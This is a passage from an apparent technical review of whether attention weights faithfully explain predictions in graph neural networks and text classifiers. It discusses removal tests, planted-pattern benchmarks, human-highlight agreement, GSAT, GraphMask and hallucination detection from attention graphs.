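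Whether the selected and control edges should also have the same total attention weight depends on the claim. To test whether large weights indicate large effects, the two sets must differ in weight. But Manvi and Tajreen claim that a backward search finds the routes that lead to the answer, so they would have to show that the edges it selects matter more than others with equally large weights.

### What holds for the group and what holds for each edge

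A passed removal test supports a claim about the selected edges only as a group. Suppose a method selects ten edges, and removing them lowers the probability of the predicted class by 0.40. One edge could cause the entire drop. Random sets of ten would usually miss that edge, so the selection would easily beat them even though its other nine edges do nothing.

On the induction task, Manvi and Tajreen's selections nearly always contained some of the heads that earlier research had linked to the task, but other such heads appeared only sometimes. Manvi and Tajreen therefore claim only that they selected enough of a working path for its removal to hurt performance, not that every selected edge is necessary.

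Removing edges one at a time, as Shin and colleagues did for GATT, measures each edge's effect but misses the importance of edges that carry the same evidence as each other. Leave-one-out scores for words have the same problem. Removing the redundant edges together shows that they matter.

Removing progressively larger groups of edges can test a threshold. If removing the top five edges lowers the probability by 0.40 and removing the top ten lowers it by 0.41, there is little evidence for including the last five. Those five may still duplicate evidence in the first five, which one can check by removing each group of five alone.

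A large drop also doesn't measure how much the edges below the threshold matter. They might matter just as much, especially if the evidence is spread over the whole neighbourhood. A good sufficiency score doesn't rule this out, since the discarded edges may contain a second set that would also have been enough.

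## Comparison with known answers and with human judgement

Researchers can also compare attention weights with a list of edges or words that ought to matter, which doesn't require altering the input as removal tests do. They make the list either by building the data so that they know which edges determine the label, or by asking people to mark the words that justify an answer.

### Graphs with a planted pattern

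Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, built four artificial graphs that many later studies have reused. For BA-Shapes, they generated a random graph of 300 nodes, attached 80 "houses" to randomly chosen nodes, and added random edges as noise. Each house has five nodes and six edges, forming a square with a triangular roof. The classifier must decide whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside the houses. Since the label follows from a node's place in its house, Ying and colleagues counted the edges of the house as the correct explanation. BA-Community joins two such graphs and adds node features. Tree-Cycles attaches rings of six nodes to a binary tree, and Tree-Grid attaches three-by-three grids instead.

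The usual measure is the AUC (the AUROC above), which is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it, with ties counting half. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so taking logarithms or rescaling all the weights together doesn't change it, but rescaling each neighbourhood separately can.

A ranking can have a high AUC even if its top edges are all wrong. Suppose there are 300 edges around the target node, six of them in the house, and a ranking puts six wrong edges first, then the six edges of the house, then the rest. Its AUC is 288/294, or 0.98, but the top six edges include none from the house.

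In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) found a milder version of this problem. On BA-Shapes, GNNExplainer had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.98, depending on the type of node. The table shows the average share of the pattern's edges that GNNExplainer found when they kept its top 6 or top 20 edges.

| Target node | Top 6 edges | Top 20 edges |
|---|---|---|
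| Top of a house | 65% | 98% |
| Middle of a house | 51% | 82% |
| Bottom of a house | 57% | 75% |
| In a ring (Tree-Cycles) | 52% | 97% |

Researchers usually set the cutoff to the size of the pattern, which someone with real data wouldn't know. This cutoff can also leave out edges the model needs. When Himmelhuber and colleagues kept only six edges for nodes at the top of a house-shaped pattern, the predicted class changed in 66% of cases.

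### Attention as a baseline for GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer is a post-hoc explainer that learns a mask for one prediction at a time. It takes the part of the graph that can affect the target node and gives every edge a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies that edge's entry in the adjacency matrix A. Gradient descent then adjusts these numbers to minimise

−log P(ŷ | A ⊙ σ(M), X)

Here ŷ is the predicted class, X contains the node features, M is the matrix being learned, σ is the logistic function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Extra penalties favour small masks with values close to 0 or 1, and a threshold removes the edges with low values. The method therefore searches for a small set of edges that is enough to preserve the prediction. This is close to what sufficiency measures.

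As a baseline for GNNExplainer, Ying and colleagues trained a separate GAT on the same data and averaged each edge's attention weights over all layers. They report that GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate on average than the alternatives, which also included a gradient method, and up to 43.0% more accurate on Tree-Grid. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) used the same attention baseline, and its learned mask, PGExplainer, beat every other method tested.

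These results are weak evidence against attention. The GAT and the network that GNNExplainer explained were different models, so a difference in accuracy could come from the models rather than the explanations. Ying and colleagues also point out that the plain average gives an edge the same score for every target node. GATT corrects this, and in the comparison by Shin and colleagues it did much better than the plain average on BA-Shapes using the same attention weights.

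BA-Shapes is also an awkward test for a GAT because its nodes have no features. If every node starts with the same vector, all the attention scores in a neighbourhood are equal, and the weighted average is the same for every node. Each layer then gives every node the same output, so a GAT can't recognise the houses. It needs some other input, such as each node's number of neighbours, and the result may depend on which input the researchers choose.

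GNNExplainer's scores vary between studies. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) lists an AUC of 0.948 for it on Tree-Cycles, while Himmelhuber and colleagues obtained 0.71. That difference is larger than many of those between competing methods.

Recent benchmarks often include GATs but use other methods to explain them. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) trains GATs on ten tasks and applies eight explainers, none of which uses the attention weights. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) includes one attention-based method, GSAT, whose training is designed to make attention informative. Shin and colleagues' 2025 comparison is therefore unusual in scoring ordinary attention weights. *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) describes a consensus that attention weights are unreliable as faithful explanations, but the experiments and proofs it cites concern correlations with gradients and GAT's fixed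 ranking of senders, not planted patterns.

*B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), a benchmark of molecules, also scores explanations for molecules without the pattern, where no atom should stand out. For GATs, GNNExplainer scored 0.76 on molecules with the pattern but only 0.37 on those without it. Min-max rescaling would also do poorly on molecules without the pattern, since it always marks at least one edge as important.

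### When attention finds the relevant nodes

Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, studied attention over nodes instead of edges. Their models use a softmax over the whole graph to give each node a weight, then remove nodes with weights below a threshold before the next layer.

They used three tasks for which they could define the correct weights. In Colors, the model counts the green nodes in a graph of red, green and blue nodes, so the green nodes should share the attention equally and the others should get none. In Triangles, the model counts triangles, and each node's attention should be proportional to the number of triangles it belongs to. In MNIST-75sp, the nodes are patches of an image of a handwritten digit, and the patches that contain part of the digit should share the attention equally.

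The table shows the AUC for their strongest type of network. The last row is for a model without attention, where a node's score is how much the output changes when that node is removed.

| Source of the node scores | Colors | Triangles | MNIST-75sp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention trained only on the task | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Attention also trained on removal scores | 0.999 | 0.88 | 0.965 |
| Attention also trained on the correct weights | 0.998 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
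| Removal scores, no attention | 0.998 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Attention trained only on the task was unreliable. Its AUC had a standard deviation of 0.31 across training runs on both Colors and MNIST-75sp, so the same procedure could find the right nodes in one run and the wrong ones in the next. On Colors, removing nodes from the input to a model without attention identified the green nodes far better.

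Knyazev and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the starting values. On Colors, the attention score is the product of a node's colour vector and a learned vector, which should point towards green. They trained the model from 100 random starts, and none of the poor ones recovered. This is because the learning signal passing through a node is multiplied by the node's attention weight. Nodes that start with small weights therefore have little influence on the rest of the network, which adapts to the nodes with larger weights. With more feature dimensions, a good start becomes less likely, and the AUC was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8.

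High accuracy did not guarantee that attention had found the right nodes. One version, which kept a fixed share of the nodes, counted correctly on all test graphs of the size used in training but on only 11% of larger ones. Its average AUC over all the test graphs was 0.79. Knyazev and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped noticeably when the AUC fell only slightly, to 0.99, so ranking most of the relevant nodes highly was not enough for this task.

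Attention can have a low AUC in this experiment and still be faithful to the model. If a model drops the green nodes and keeps the red ones, its count depends on the red ones. The weights correctly show this mistake, even though they are a poor guide to which nodes matter for the task.

### When the model takes another route

The same problem affects planted edges. Himmelhuber and colleagues tested which parts of a house-shaped group of nodes a trained graph network needs to recognise a node in the middle row. The network predicted the right label in nearly all cases from the whole house, but also from the triangle alone or the square alone.

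Suppose a model uses only the triangle in the house pattern. A perfectly faithful explanation gives a score of 1 to the triangle's three edges and 0 to all others. Its AUC is only 0.75 when measured against all six edges of the house, because three of them rank above every edge outside the house and the other three tie with those outside edges. An explanation that marks the whole house would get an AUC of 1, even though it includes three edges the model doesn't use.

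*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that a model may predict poorly and rely on something entirely different from the planted pattern, in which case the pattern can't be used to judge its explanations. It also warns that trivial baselines can recover the correct answer in some existing datasets. On BA-Shapes, distance alone is a strong clue, since the edges nearest to a node in a house mostly belong to that house. Shin and colleagues noticed that GATT strongly favoured the nearest edges, even within a house, which may account for some of its high AUC.

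Researchers can remove the uncertainty about the model by setting its parameters by hand. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, built 14 graph networks that each detect one chemical pattern in a molecule. An atom sends a message to another only if both atoms and the bond between them fit part of the pattern, so the network works like a logical circuit. The networks made no errors on millions of real molecules, so if an explainer marks the wrong atoms, the mistake can't come from the model.

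GNNExplainer and PGExplainer were no better than chance on most of these patterns. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the input changes from a blank one to the real one, ranked the atoms perfectly for 11 of the 14 networks. But when Matuszek and colleagues changed the formula that combines the atoms into a final answer, Integrated Gradients ranked them perfectly for only one network, although the networks still classified every molecule correctly. Good results on a planted pattern may therefore depend on details of the model that don't affect its predictions.

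These networks have no attention layers, so they can't show how well attention would do. A GAT with parameters set by hand would allow a similar test. When a model's decision rule is unknown, agreement with a planted pattern shows only that an explanation matches how the researchers built the data. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) therefore reports such agreement as plausibility and treats faithfulness separately.

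### Words that people highlight

For text, the known answer usually comes from annotators. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) used e-SNLI, a dataset in which people highlighted the words that explain why one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The study tested attention on about 3,000 pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first. Annotators had highlighted about 18% of the words in these pairs.

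Nguyen and colleagues' model reads each sentence with an LSTM. Attention compares each word's vector in one sentence with a single vector that summarises the other sentence. To compare the attention weights with the highlights, they count a word as selected if its weight is above a cutoff ε. They vary ε and plot the share of highlighted words selected against the share of other words selected.

The cutoff can change the agreement a great deal, even when the model and the person's highlights stay the same. Suppose five words have weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and a person highlights the second and third. With τ = 0.5, linear rescaling puts the cutoff at 0.225, which selects the first two words, including one of the highlighted words. Log rescaling puts it at 0.141, which selects the first three, including both highlighted words.

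Varying ε avoids relying on one arbitrary cutoff, but each cutoff still tends to select a larger proportion of the words in a short sentence than in a long one.

Nguyen and colleagues also built a simple heuristic that doesn't use the trained model. It scores each word by adding up the similarity between its vector and the vectors of the words in the other sentence, leaving out common words such as "the". It then uses min-max rescaling to put the scores between 0 and 1. These scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the human highlights.

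They next used the heuristic as the reference and measured how well the human highlights and the attention weights matched it. This required a second cutoff to decide which words count as important under the heuristic. The table gives the AUC for several values of this cutoff.

| Cutoff for the heuristic | Human highlights | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
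| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The human highlights matched the heuristic worse than chance at a cutoff of 0.4, but moderately well at 0.5. Across all the cutoffs Nguyen and colleagues tried, the highlights matched the heuristic better than attention did in 85% of cases. The researchers say that attention did better at cutoffs between 0.42 and 0.5, although in their own figures the highlights did better at 0.5.

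They conclude that attention has very low plausibility in this model. Much of the weight fell on determiners and punctuation, while people mostly highlighted nouns, verbs and adjectives. But a large weight on a full stop may pass on information the LSTM has carried there from the nouns and verbs.

The two references also emphasize different words. Annotators were told to focus on the less obvious words and not on parts that both sentences repeat. The heuristic favours those repeated parts, because identical words have the highest possible similarity. A method could therefore agree better with one reference by agreeing less with the other.

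A more basic limitation is that the annotators never saw the model. Their highlights would be the same for every model trained on the data, even if two models relied on different words. This matters for SNLI because some kinds of words are much more common in one class than in others. For example, words about animals and the outdoors often appear when the second sentence follows from the first, and a simple model can guess the class well from the second sentence alone. Nguyen and colleagues note that attention weights that reflected such a shortcut would look implausible to anyone who didn't know about the bias. Agreement with people therefore measures plausibility, and a faithful explanation of a model that uses a shortcut should agree poorly with their highlights.

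### Preferred by people but hard to search with

*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* tested both properties on the same models. The task is to decide what one person or thing in a sentence feels about another or does to it. The study used the datasets MPQA, which covers opinions in general, and GFBF, which covers whether someone or something helps or harms another. Annotators had marked the words that express each relation. One model learned its attention in the ordinary way, while the other had an extra training term that pulled its attention weights towards an equal share for each marked word.

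For MPQA, the researchers showed crowd workers both models' attention for the same sentences, using only cases where both predictions were correct. Workers found the ordinary attention sensible 87.9% of the time and the trained attention 93.3%. In direct comparisons, they preferred the trained attention 34.7% of the time and the ordinary attention 18.0%.

The faithfulness test asked how quickly someone could find the most influential word by following the weights. The researchers replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, and the word whose replacement lowered the model's confidence most counted as the most influential. They then sorted the words by attention weight, from largest to smallest. The number of probes is the position of the influential word in this list:

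probes = 1 + number of words with a larger attention weight

One example is "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive." If "hurt" is the most influential word and only "Medicare" has a larger attention weight, probing the words in order of weight finds "hurt" on the second probe. For a sentence of n words, a random order takes (n + 1)/2 probes on average. The researchers also added up the attention on all the words ranked above the most influential one. This sum is about 0.5 for a random order.

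On MPQA, the trained attention did worse than a random order on both measures. It needed about 17 probes, and the words it ranked too high held 0.688 of the attention. On GFBF, however, the same training reduced the number of probes from 8.46 to 2.02 and the misplaced attention from 0.78 to 0.10 when the prediction was correct. Human annotations for just 100 training examples were enough to reduce the number of probes to 2.06.

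The researchers suspect that the difference comes from the length of the marked passages, which average fewer than two words in GFBF but more than four in MPQA. In "dissatisfaction over", for example, the model may not need "over", but the training still pulls attention towards it. Longer passages can explain a few extra probes but hardly 17, because about five would be enough if the passage had the largest weights and usually contained the most influential word. The MPQA model probably often relied on words outside the passage, or its attention often did not favour the marked words in new sentences.

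The probe test covers only one word per sentence and, like leave-one-out scores, can miss redundant evidence. But it measures how the model responds, which the crowd workers could not see. Their preference for the trained attention on MPQA was statistically significant, but it would have been just as strong if the model had used none of the highlighted words.

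## Models trained to make attention informative, or to read it

Training attention to match the words people mark can make it look better without making it more faithful. Some researchers have instead changed the model or its training so that attention reflects what the prediction depends on. Others leave attention unchanged and train a second model to extract information from it.

### Keeping each vector close to its word

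Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, trace the problem with recurrent networks to the training objective, which rewards a classifier only for getting the category right, not for keeping the vector at each position similar to the word at that position.

Because the final layer is linear, they could calculate what a trained model would predict if all the attention went to one position. In one sentence they plot from the film reviews, most positions in an ordinary LSTM would give nearly the same probability as the full prediction. For the AG News articles that the model classified correctly, a single position gave an average probability of 0.887. This helps explain why shuffling the weights often changed so little.

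Their first remedy, called tying, adds a penalty to the training loss:

(δ/T) Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖²

Here e_t is the input vector of word t, h_t is the LSTM's vector at the same position, T is the number of words and δ sets the strength of the penalty. The second remedy hides 15% of the words and trains the network to predict them as a side task, much as BERT is trained. With tying, the average single-position probability on AG News fell to 0.615, so fewer positions could produce a confident prediction alone.

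The table shows F1 scores in percent for models with additive attention. The number in brackets is the change when equal weights replace the learned ones.

| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Tying | Predicting hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (−2.8) | 83.5 (−7.0) | 82.8 (−5.9) |
| AG News | 95.9 (−2.3) | 95.0 (−3.3) | 95.2 (−1.5) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (−9.8) | 91.4 (−39.7) | 91.5 (−76.3) |
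| IMDb | 88.3 (−10.0) | 87.1 (−56.2) | 87.5 (−22.8) |
| Anaemia | 92.4 (−21.6) | 91.3 (−31.4) | 89.7 (−35.0) |

On most datasets, the predictions came to depend much more on the attention weights, with little loss of accuracy. That removes one objection to reading the weights, but it doesn't show that the largest weights fall on the words that matter, because Tutek and Šnajder did not remove any words to test this.

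Some of the drops may also exaggerate the effect. With dot-product attention and tying, equal weights lowered the F1 score on the anaemia data from 91.0 to 0, so the model recognised no positive cases. This can happen if averaging in many neutral positions leaves every text slightly on the negative side of the decision boundary, even though the average still contains the evidence.

The benefit may not extend to deeper networks. In preliminary tests on IMDb, giving all inputs equal attention weights lowered the tied model's score by 56.2 points with one LSTM layer but only 7.6 with three. Tutek and Šnajder recommend their methods to anyone who wants to interpret attention, but warn that they are not foolproof.

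### A fixed factor for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, add a factor that doesn't depend on context. The summary vector becomes

Σ_i α_i s_i h_i

where s_i is a number that the model learns for the word at position i. The word "terrible" gets the same factor in every review, whatever the words around it. In the simplest version, the model learns one number per vocabulary word, multiplies the word's input vector by it and adds up the elements of the result.

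They tested five kinds of network on five datasets by deleting words from the text. The table gives averages for this simplest version. The first two rows show the share of words they had to delete, in order of importance, before the predicted class changed (lower is better). The last two show how often deleting only the top-ranked word changed the class (higher is better).

| Test and ranking | Additive attention | Additive, with scaling | Dot-product attention | Dot-product, with scaling |
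|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share deleted, attention weight | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Share deleted, weight × gradient | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Top word, attention weight | 8.4% | 7.3% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| Top word, weight × gradient | 11.7% | 14.0% | 8.2% | 11.8% |

Scaling helps a great deal when the ranking multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. For hospital discharge summaries, which average 2,180 words, the number of deletions fell from about 220 to 44. Ranking by attention weights alone improved only slightly on one test and got worse on the other.

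The formula suggests why. With a linear final layer, the word at position i contributes α_i s_i u_i to the class score, where u_i is again the vector's projection on that score. The gradient with respect to α_i is s_i u_i, so multiplying it by α_i gives the full contribution. The weight alone leaves out s_i, which can be large, small or negative. Scaling therefore moves part of a word's importance from the attention weight to s_i, which an attention plot doesn't show.

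Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that weight times gradient in the scaled models beat three other explainers, including Integrated Gradients, in 40 of 50 comparisons. But they applied the other explainers to models without scaling. Scaling usually improved those explainers too, so part of the advantage comes from the scaled models being easier to explain by any method.

### GSAT: dropping edges at random

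For graphs, the best-known attempt to build informative attention is Graph Stochastic Attention, or GSAT, from Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. It replaces the softmax with a separate probability for each edge and classifies whole graphs, such as molecules, in four steps:

1. A graph network computes a vector for every node.
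2. For each edge, a small network converts the vectors of its two nodes into a probability p between 0 and 1.
3. During training, GSAT keeps the edge with probability p and drops it otherwise, with a new random draw each time.
4. The same graph network processes the remaining graph and predicts the class.

These probabilities don't have to sum to 1 over a neighbourhood, so the number of neighbours doesn't automatically make them larger or smaller.

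The training loss is the usual classification loss plus β times a penalty:

Σ_edges [p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r))]

The designer chooses a fixed probability r, called the prior, which is 0.7 by default. The penalty measures how far each edge's probability p is from r. With r = 0.7, the penalty is 0 for p = 0.7, about 0.36 for p = 1 and about 1.20 for p = 0.

The penalty comes from the information bottleneck, the principle that a model should pass on as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about everything else in the input. If every edge had probability r, the random selection would carry no information about which edges the model favoured. The penalty is, up to a constant, an upper bound on how much information the selection carries.

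Its derivative with respect to p is

log(p/(1 − p)) − log(r/(1 − r))

This is positive when p is above r and negative when p is below it, so training pushes p towards r. If dropping an edge doesn't change the prediction, nothing opposes this push and the edge's probability drifts to r. But if a class depends on a house with six edges, and each edge survives with probability 0.7, the whole house survives only 12% of the time. The resulting errors push those probabilities towards 1.

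An irrelevant edge in GSAT therefore ends up with a probability near 0.7, not 0, so a cutoff of 0.5 would keep nearly every edge. Miao and colleagues instead rank the edges by probability and select from the top.

### GSAT's results

GSAT was tested on datasets where the correct edges are known. In BA-2Motifs, each graph contains either a house-shaped pattern or a ring. Mutag consists of real molecules, some of which cause mutations, and the correct edges are those in two chemical groups associated with mutation. In Spurious-Motif, one of three small patterns determines the class, but during training each pattern usually appears with a particular type of background. At the 90% setting, pattern and background match in 90% of training graphs, while test graphs combine them at random.

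The table shows the AUC for the edges when the base is a standard graph network with no attention of its own. GraphMask, described below, is another learned mask.

| Method | BA-2Motifs | Mutag | MNIST-75sp | Spurious-Motif, 50% | Spurious-Motif, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| PGExplainer | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| GraphMask | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
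| GSAT | 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| GSAT, starting from a trained model | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

GSAT's AUC also varied less between runs. On Mutag, its standard deviation over ten runs was 0.005, compared with 0.17 for PGExplainer. However, the post-hoc explainers were applied to other models, so some of the gap may reflect what those models had learned. The original PGExplainer paper reported an AUC of 0.87 on Mutag, using a model selected for the purpose.

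GSAT did not lower accuracy on ordinary data. On MNIST-75sp, accuracy rose from 95.7% to 96.2%. On a dataset of molecules tested against HIV, for which no correct edges are known, the prediction AUC stayed at about 0.77. On Spurious-Motif at the 50% setting, where guessing would give 33%, accuracy rose from 39.9% to 52.7%.

But a model can find the right edges without predicting well. With a more powerful base network, GSAT reached an edge AUC of 0.89 at the 90% setting, while accuracy fell from 61.4% to 57.0%. GSAT also drops edges but never nodes, so a node's own features can still affect the prediction when all its edges have low probabilities. The model may therefore rely on those features even when its edge AUC is high.

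Miao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the information bottleneck selects exactly the pattern that determines the label and ignores spurious correlations. One assumption is that the label also determines the pattern, apart from independent noise. This doesn't strictly hold in Mutag, where either of two chemical groups can accompany the same label. The proof also concerns the ideal objective rather than the approximation used to train GSAT.

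Removing parts of GSAT shows that the randomness matters. On Spurious-Motif at the 50% setting, the edge AUC was 0.80 for the full method, 0.66 without the penalty, 0.60 without the randomness and 0.63 without either. The penalty alone was slightly worse than neither part. This makes sense because multiplying every irrelevant message by 0.7 leaves its content intact, and later layers can compensate for the smaller size. With the more powerful base network, the differences were much smaller (0.83 for the full method and 0.79 without either part).

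Miao and colleagues suggest that these results also count against the attention in GAT, which has no random dropping. The evidence is indirect because none of the versions they tested used the softmax over neighbourhoods that GAT uses.

### When the edge probabilities barely vary

GSAT needs the important edges to rise clearly above r. *i-WiViG* (Obadic, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) found that they don't always do so on graphs made from images. Its model divides a picture into 64 square windows and connects each window to the nine most similar ones. The datasets contain photographs of scenes (SUN397), aerial photographs (RESISC45), and aerial photographs of Dutch neighbourhoods scored for how pleasant they are to live in (Liveability).

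With r = 0.5, GSAT's edge probabilities averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.03 on SUN397. On Liveability, the standard deviation rounded to zero. Min-max rescaling would still spread such values from 0 to 1 and make some edges look decisive.

Obadic and colleagues then added edges to an empty graph in order of importance (insertion), or removed them from the full graph in the same order (deletion), and scored each ranking by the area under the performance curve. A good ranking has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. The table lists the insertion score first.

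| Method | SUN397 | RESISC45 | Liveability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.55 / 0.36 | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.73 |
| GSAT | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.83 |
| i-WiViG | 0.84 / 0.33 | 0.90 / 0.45 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

GSAT's insertion scores are high, and on Liveability its insertion score is the best of the three, but its deletion scores are practically the same as its insertion scores. Adding or removing edges in a random order would also give equal insertion and deletion scores on average, because adding a random 30% of the edges leaves the same kind of graph as removing a random 70%. So these high insertion scores mostly mean that the model works well with few edges, whichever they are.

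*i-WiViG* replaces GSAT's penalty with

λ_G Σ α(1 − α) + λ_B Σ (α − B)²

where α is the edge's probability. The first term is smallest when α is 0 or 1, and the second controls how many edges survive. The standard deviation rose to between 0.35 and 0.41, and the gap between insertion and deletion widened on all three datasets.

The formula may not explain this result. For the classification tasks, Obadic and colleagues set B to 0.7, λ_B to 0.1 and λ_G to 0.01. The second term then outweighs the first, and the total is smallest at α ≈ 0.72 for every edge, which would pull the probabilities toward that value. The second term may be meant to apply to the average probability instead of each edge. They also write GSAT's loss without the factor β. If they gave GSAT's penalty full weight, a smaller β might have let the probabilities spread out.

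### Learned masks for a finished model

GSAT changes the model it explains, whereas *GNNExplainer* and other learned-mask methods leave the model unchanged and search for edges it doesn't need. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, show how such a mask can mislead when fitted to a single example.

In their test, each graph has one central node with 6 to 12 coloured edges leading into it. The model has to decide whether one colour has more edges than another, for example more black than blue. It answers every case correctly, so it must count all the black and blue edges.

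Suppose a model must decide whether a graph has more black edges than blue, and the graph has five black edges, three blue and two red. A mask that keeps only one black edge gives the same answer, because one is more than zero. If there are fewer black edges than blue, the mask can drop every edge, because zero is not more than zero. Such a mask preserves the prediction but misses most of the edges that the model counted. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias, because the search for a mask starts from the known answer and looks for the fewest edges that reproduce it.

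GraphMask trains one small network on many graphs to decide which edges to drop. For each edge in each layer, this network receives only the two nodes' vectors and the message between them, so it can't use the final prediction. GraphMask replaces a dropped message with a learned constant vector instead of deleting it, because a graph network can become unstable when a node loses many of its neighbours.

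The table shows how well each method found the black and blue edges. Precision is the share of selected edges that were correct, and recall is the share of correct edges selected.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest sufficient set | 100% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100% | 16.8% |
| GraphMask fitted to single graphs | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% |
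| GraphMask trained on many graphs | 98.8% | 100% |

The same bias appeared in a real question-answering model with three graph layers. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, about half of them in the first layer, and accuracy fell by only 0.4%. Masks fitted to single examples kept very different edges, with only 0.4% of them in the first layer and 91% in the last. But removing the first layer's edges lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the last layer's, so these masks had favoured the wrong layer.

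Training on many graphs doesn't guarantee a good mask either. On the Mutag dataset, Miao and colleagues found that GraphMask and PGExplainer selected good edges after 5 to 10 passes through the data, then got worse as their training loss continued to fall. It is hard to tell when to stop training without already knowing which edges are correct.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues also compared GraphMask with the built-in weights of one of their language models, which works out who did what to whom in a sentence. The model multiplies every message by a gate between 0 and 1. These gates are not softmax weights, but they could also be interpreted as measures of importance. Removing the messages with the lowest gates, 42% of the total, lowered the F1 score by 16.1%. GraphMask removed 96% of the messages and lowered it by only 0.62%. GraphMask is expected to do better because it is trained to preserve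 the model's output. The large loss from removing low-gate messages is more informative, because it shows that messages with small built-in weights can still matter to the prediction.

### Detecting hallucinations from attention

Attention weights can also serve as data for another model. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) uses them to detect hallucinations, which are statements by a language model that are false or that its input doesn't support. The paper's system, CHARM, turns the language model's attention into a graph whose nodes are tokens. An edge connects two tokens if at least one head in any layer gives that connection a weight above 0.05. Each edge stores the weights from all heads and layers, with those at or below 0.05 set to zero. A graph network then learns from labelled examples to identify which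 tokens or answers are hallucinated.

Two of the datasets, NQ for answering questions and CNN for summarising news, test whether the model's text agrees with a document it was given. Using only attention, CHARM had an AUROC of 0.748 on NQ and 0.754 on CNN. The best competing methods reached 0.730 and 0.744. One of them, Lookback Lens, uses the ratio of attention on the prompt to attention on the text generated so far.

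Attention was less useful for other kinds of error. On WinoBias, which tests for gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to, CHARM scored 0.704 with attention alone, while a simple classifier on the language model's internal vectors scored 0.766. CHARM scored 0.778 with both attention and the internal vectors. On arithmetic problems, using both also worked better than using either alone.

Frasca and colleagues varied the threshold on NQ. AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve.

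| Threshold | Average edges per graph | Share of edges removed | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,119 | 99.3% | 38.4% |
| 0.1 | 7,459 | 95.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.05 | 14,884 | 90.6% | 40.3% |
| 0.01 | 58,999 | 64.5% | 40.3% |
| 0.001 | 197,785 | 2.6% | 40.1% |

CHARM could discard 95% of the edges by setting a threshold on attention weight, without losing accuracy. The edges were removed only from the detector's input, after the language model had used all of them to write its answer. The result shows that the large weights contain most of the information the detector can use, but not what would happen if the language model lost the small ones.

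The edges between tokens in CHARM carry information. A version without them scored 0.708 on CNN, compared with 0.754 for the full system, but the difference on the arithmetic problems was only about 0.01.

If a detector can accurately identify hallucinations from attention weights, then attention patterns differ between correct and hallucinated text, but no single weight necessarily explains why a hallucination occurred. For example, if a language model attended more to its own earlier words whenever its answer was uncertain, a detector could use this pattern to find errors even if changing the attention would not correct any of them. The detector also combines weights from every head and layer, so a particular weight may mean little without the others.

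The patterns are also partly specific to the dataset. When Frasca and colleagues trained CHARM on NQ and tested it on CNN, its AUROC was 0.641 instead of 0.754, lower than Lookback Lens's 0.686.

### Learning which words people would mark

In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trains a small network, ExpNet, to predict from BERT's attention which words people would mark as the reason for a label. BERT adds a special token to the start of each text and makes its prediction from that token's vector. For each word, ExpNet receives 24 attention weights, one from the word to this token and one from the token to the word in each of the last layer's 12 heads. It learns how to combine the heads instead of using their average or maximum.

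Mihaila used three tasks: sentiment (SST-2), hate speech (HateXplain) and grammatical acceptability (CoLA). People had labelled the training examples only for the hate speech task. For the other two, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the training labels, and people annotated the test sets. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third.

| | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
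|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet, F1 | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Best of 12 other methods, F1 | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Random selection, F1 | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

ExpNet had the highest F1 score on every task, which suggests that some links between attention and human highlights carry over from one task to another. On CoLA, though, random selection beat all 12 older methods, and the lower end of ExpNet's 95% confidence interval (0.389) is barely above the score for random selection.

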